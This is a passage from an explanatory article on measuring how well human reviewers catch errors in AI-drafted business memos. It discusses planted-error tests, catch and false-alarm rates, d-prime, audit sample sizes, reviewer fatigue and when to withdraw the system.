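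The experts therefore missed more than half of the planted errors, even though the errors were large and the experts had already formed their own view. The errors were also common, affecting more than a fifth of the scores. Reviewers could well catch a smaller share in a company where errors are rarer.

The researchers had removed planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. This makes the test fairer to the experts, but a company shouldn't automatically do the same. In the supplier memo, a reviewer also needs outside knowledge to find the breach of the board's 70% limit, and finding it is part of the job. The organiser should keep such errors if the reviewer had access to the relevant document, and count them separately.

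The experts also often recognised an error without changing their own rating. They changed 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues present this as a gap between detecting an error and acting on it. The finding is less worrying than that description suggests, because an expert whose first rating was right had no reason to change it after seeing a wrong score.

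In a company, an AI-generated recommendation goes ahead unless someone changes or stops it. A reviewer who doubts a figure in it but says nothing therefore has the same effect as one who never noticed the error. A test should record separately whether the reviewer noticed the error, reported it and got it corrected. If reviewers notice most errors but don't report them, the company has a problem with authority or culture that more training in spotting errors won't solve.

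### What 18 out of 40 means

Suppose the manufacturer plants 40 errors in old memos and its reviewers catch 18. The catch rate is 45%, but another 40 errors of the same kind would probably give a different number. The 95% interval runs from about 31% to 60%, and the method used to calculate it gives a range that includes the true rate about 95 times in 100. The company can conclude that its reviewers miss many errors, but it can't tell whether they miss 40% or nearly 70%.

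The interval would be wider still if several errors were in the same memo, because a reviewer who reads one memo carelessly may miss all of them. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. If the reviewers catch 24 of 40 after a training course, the rise from 45% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

A catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. To measure false alarms, the test must include drafts that someone has already checked thoroughly and found sound. If reviewers object to 10% of these, their false-alarm rate is 10%.

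Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates into one measure. It assumes that every draft raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when the suspicion passes a certain level. Faulty drafts usually raise more suspicion than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the difference between the average suspicion for faulty drafts and the average for sound ones, measured in standard deviations.

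If d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell faulty drafts from sound ones at all. A d′ of 3 means that the groups hardly overlap. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. The function z converts a percentage into a position on that curve:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(45%) − z(10%) = −0.13 + 1.28 ≈ 1.16.

These reviewers can therefore tell the difference, but not well. The table shows what would happen if they kept the same ability and only became more or less willing to object.

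| False-alarm rate | Catch rate when d′ is 1.16 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 74% |

Telling reviewers to be stricter could raise the catch rate to 74% without making them any better at spotting errors. That may be the right choice for high-stakes decisions. When faults are rare, reviewers may get used to sound drafts. If they begin to object to only 2% of sound drafts, they could miss more than four-fifths of the faulty ones, even though their ability to spot errors has not changed (top row).

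By contrast, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors but wrongly objects to 30% of sound drafts has a d′ of only 0.78. This reviewer catches more errors than the manufacturer's team does, but is worse at telling good drafts from bad ones. The team's d′ is uncertain too. If its 10% rate of wrong objections comes from 4 objections to 40 sound drafts, its true d′ could be from about 0.5 to 1.8.

### When an audit finds no errors

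A company can also audit approved drafts by having someone check a random sample again in detail. Approved drafts may still contain errors even if the audit finds none. If a share p of approved drafts have an error, the chance that k random drafts are all free of errors is (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, an audit of 50 drafts would find no errors 36% of the time.

To see how high the error rate could still be, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

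(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/k.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 50 clean drafts, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. If it approves 200 such drafts a year, up to about 12 could contain an error. Lijo's rule that a company needs about 890 clean board memos before it can stop checking comes from the same formula.

This also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If the auditor catches only 45% of errors, 50 clean audits are consistent with an error rate of up to about 13%. The auditor needs more time and better access to the sources than the original reviewer had. Otherwise, the audit mostly repeats the review.

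### What routine figures can show

Planted errors and audits take work, so companies tend to rely on figures that their software already collects, such as the approval rate. Reviewers might approve 98% of drafts because the system produced two faulty drafts in 100 and they stopped both. The rate would be the same if the system produced 15 faulty drafts and the reviewers barely read any, sending two back for spelling mistakes. A test with planted errors would quickly distinguish these cases.

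Override rates have the same weakness. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, which encourages staff to disagree with it regularly. Green objects that overrides often make decisions worse, and that an organisation should improve or stop using a system that needs many of them. A target for overrides would probably produce pointless changes, like the small adjustments managers made to sales forecasts.

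The reasons for overrides are more informative than their number. If reviewers keep correcting the same notice period, the company should fix the document collection. If nobody can explain a group of overrides, the reviewers may have been guessing. A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating. If the rate falls from 12% to 2% after an upgrade, the new model may be better or reviewers may be checking less carefully, so this is a good time to repeat the planted-error test.

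Review time can show that a review wasn't done properly, since nobody can read a contract and two sets of accounts in four minutes. A long review doesn't prove that the work was careful, because the reviewer may have been slowed by a confusing memo or a phone call. A short review can also be sensible when errors are rare, as the checking-time model implies. A log of the source documents that the reviewer opened is better evidence than review time, although the reviewer may not have read them.

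Later outcomes can show whether the review caught factual errors. If the company sends a termination notice on the wrong date, it will soon find out. Forecasts are much harder to check this way, since a single outcome can't show whether a probability estimate such as 9% was right. The company also never learns what would have happened under a plan it rejected.

Routine figures are more useful when combined with a catch rate. Suppose reviewers found nine serious faults in real drafts last year and catch about 45% of planted ones. The drafts then probably contained about 20 serious faults, of which 11 escaped. Since the interval for the catch rate runs from 31% to 60%, anywhere from 6 to 20 could have escaped. If the real faults were harder to find than the planted ones, as the airport results suggest they might be, the number would be higher.

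### Workload and fatigue

A review that passes its test can fail months later if drafts start arriving faster than people can read them. This is likely with an AI system, which can double the number of drafts while the number of reviewers stays the same. At 68 minutes each, the best checking time in the earlier example, five board memos would take nearly six hours of concentrated reading.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly reviewers of AI-written memos tire, but research on airport screeners gives reason for concern. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that period. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), an airport security research newsletter, describes a study in which screeners with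 a high workload began missing more planted threats after ten minutes. Detection dropped by 2% at first and then more steeply. Reading memos is more varied than inspecting bags, so ten minutes isn't a limit for risk officers, but approving a long queue of similar purchase orders is fairly close to baggage screening.

Supervising AI can also be dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each. That left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers, or on borderline cases. The study didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it can't show whether their preferred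 method catches more.

Reviewers who focus on the AI's known weaknesses still need to check a random sample of the other drafts, because an update to the AI may introduce new kinds of error.

More recent work treats the problem as organisational rather than individual. Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational factors that affect oversight. In *Checking, checking*, Sandle (2026) concludes from survey findings that organisations shouldn't treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard.

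To check for fatigue, the organiser can plant errors of similar difficulty in drafts that reviewers read early and late in the day, or in quiet and busy weeks, and compare the combined catch rates. If reviewers catch clearly fewer errors late in the day or in busy weeks, asking them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help. Breaks, a daily limit and a mixture of tasks are more promising. The company can also stop sending people drafts that don't need individual review.

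### When to change the review or withdraw the system

The right fix for a failing review depends on why it is failing. For example, giving a tired reviewer more time per draft without shortening the queue only makes their day longer.

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve memos without opening the main sources | Too little time, or too much trust in the system | More time for each memo, and no approval until the reviewer has recorded the checks |
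| The catch rate falls late in the day or in busy weeks | Too many drafts | Fewer items per reviewer, with sampling for low-stakes drafts |
| Reviewers catch wrong digits but miss contract breaches or missing options | They lack the necessary knowledge | Another reviewer who knows the subject |
| Reviewers notice faults but the drafts go ahead unchanged | They lack authority or fear the plan's sponsor | An independent reviewer whose objection holds the action |
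| Reviewers object to sound and faulty drafts about equally often | They can't tell them apart | Better sources and a different reviewer, with no reliance on the review until a new test |
| Too many serious errors still escape after these changes | Review can't make this use safe enough | Withdraw the system from this use |

The company should decide before the test how many escaped errors it will tolerate. Otherwise, whoever bought the system can say that a catch rate of 45% is about what they expected. For decisions that could ruin the company, planning with the lower end of the interval around the catch rate is safer.

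Suppose the manufacturer's system drafts 50 board memos a year and 10% have a serious fault. A review that catches 45% of them lets between two and three faulty memos through each year. At a catch rate of 31%, between three and four get through. To decide whether that justifies withdrawing the system, the manufacturer needs to know how often its own analysts make serious mistakes, so it should audit some memos that people wrote without AI and that went through the same review. If only one faulty memo a year gets through when analysts write the memos, the AI system is increasing the company's risk.

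The manufacturer doesn't have to withdraw the system completely. It could still use the system to find contract clauses and run calculations, while an analyst chooses the options and writes the recommendation. It could let the system draft board memos again once a new version or a better review passes the test that the old one failed.
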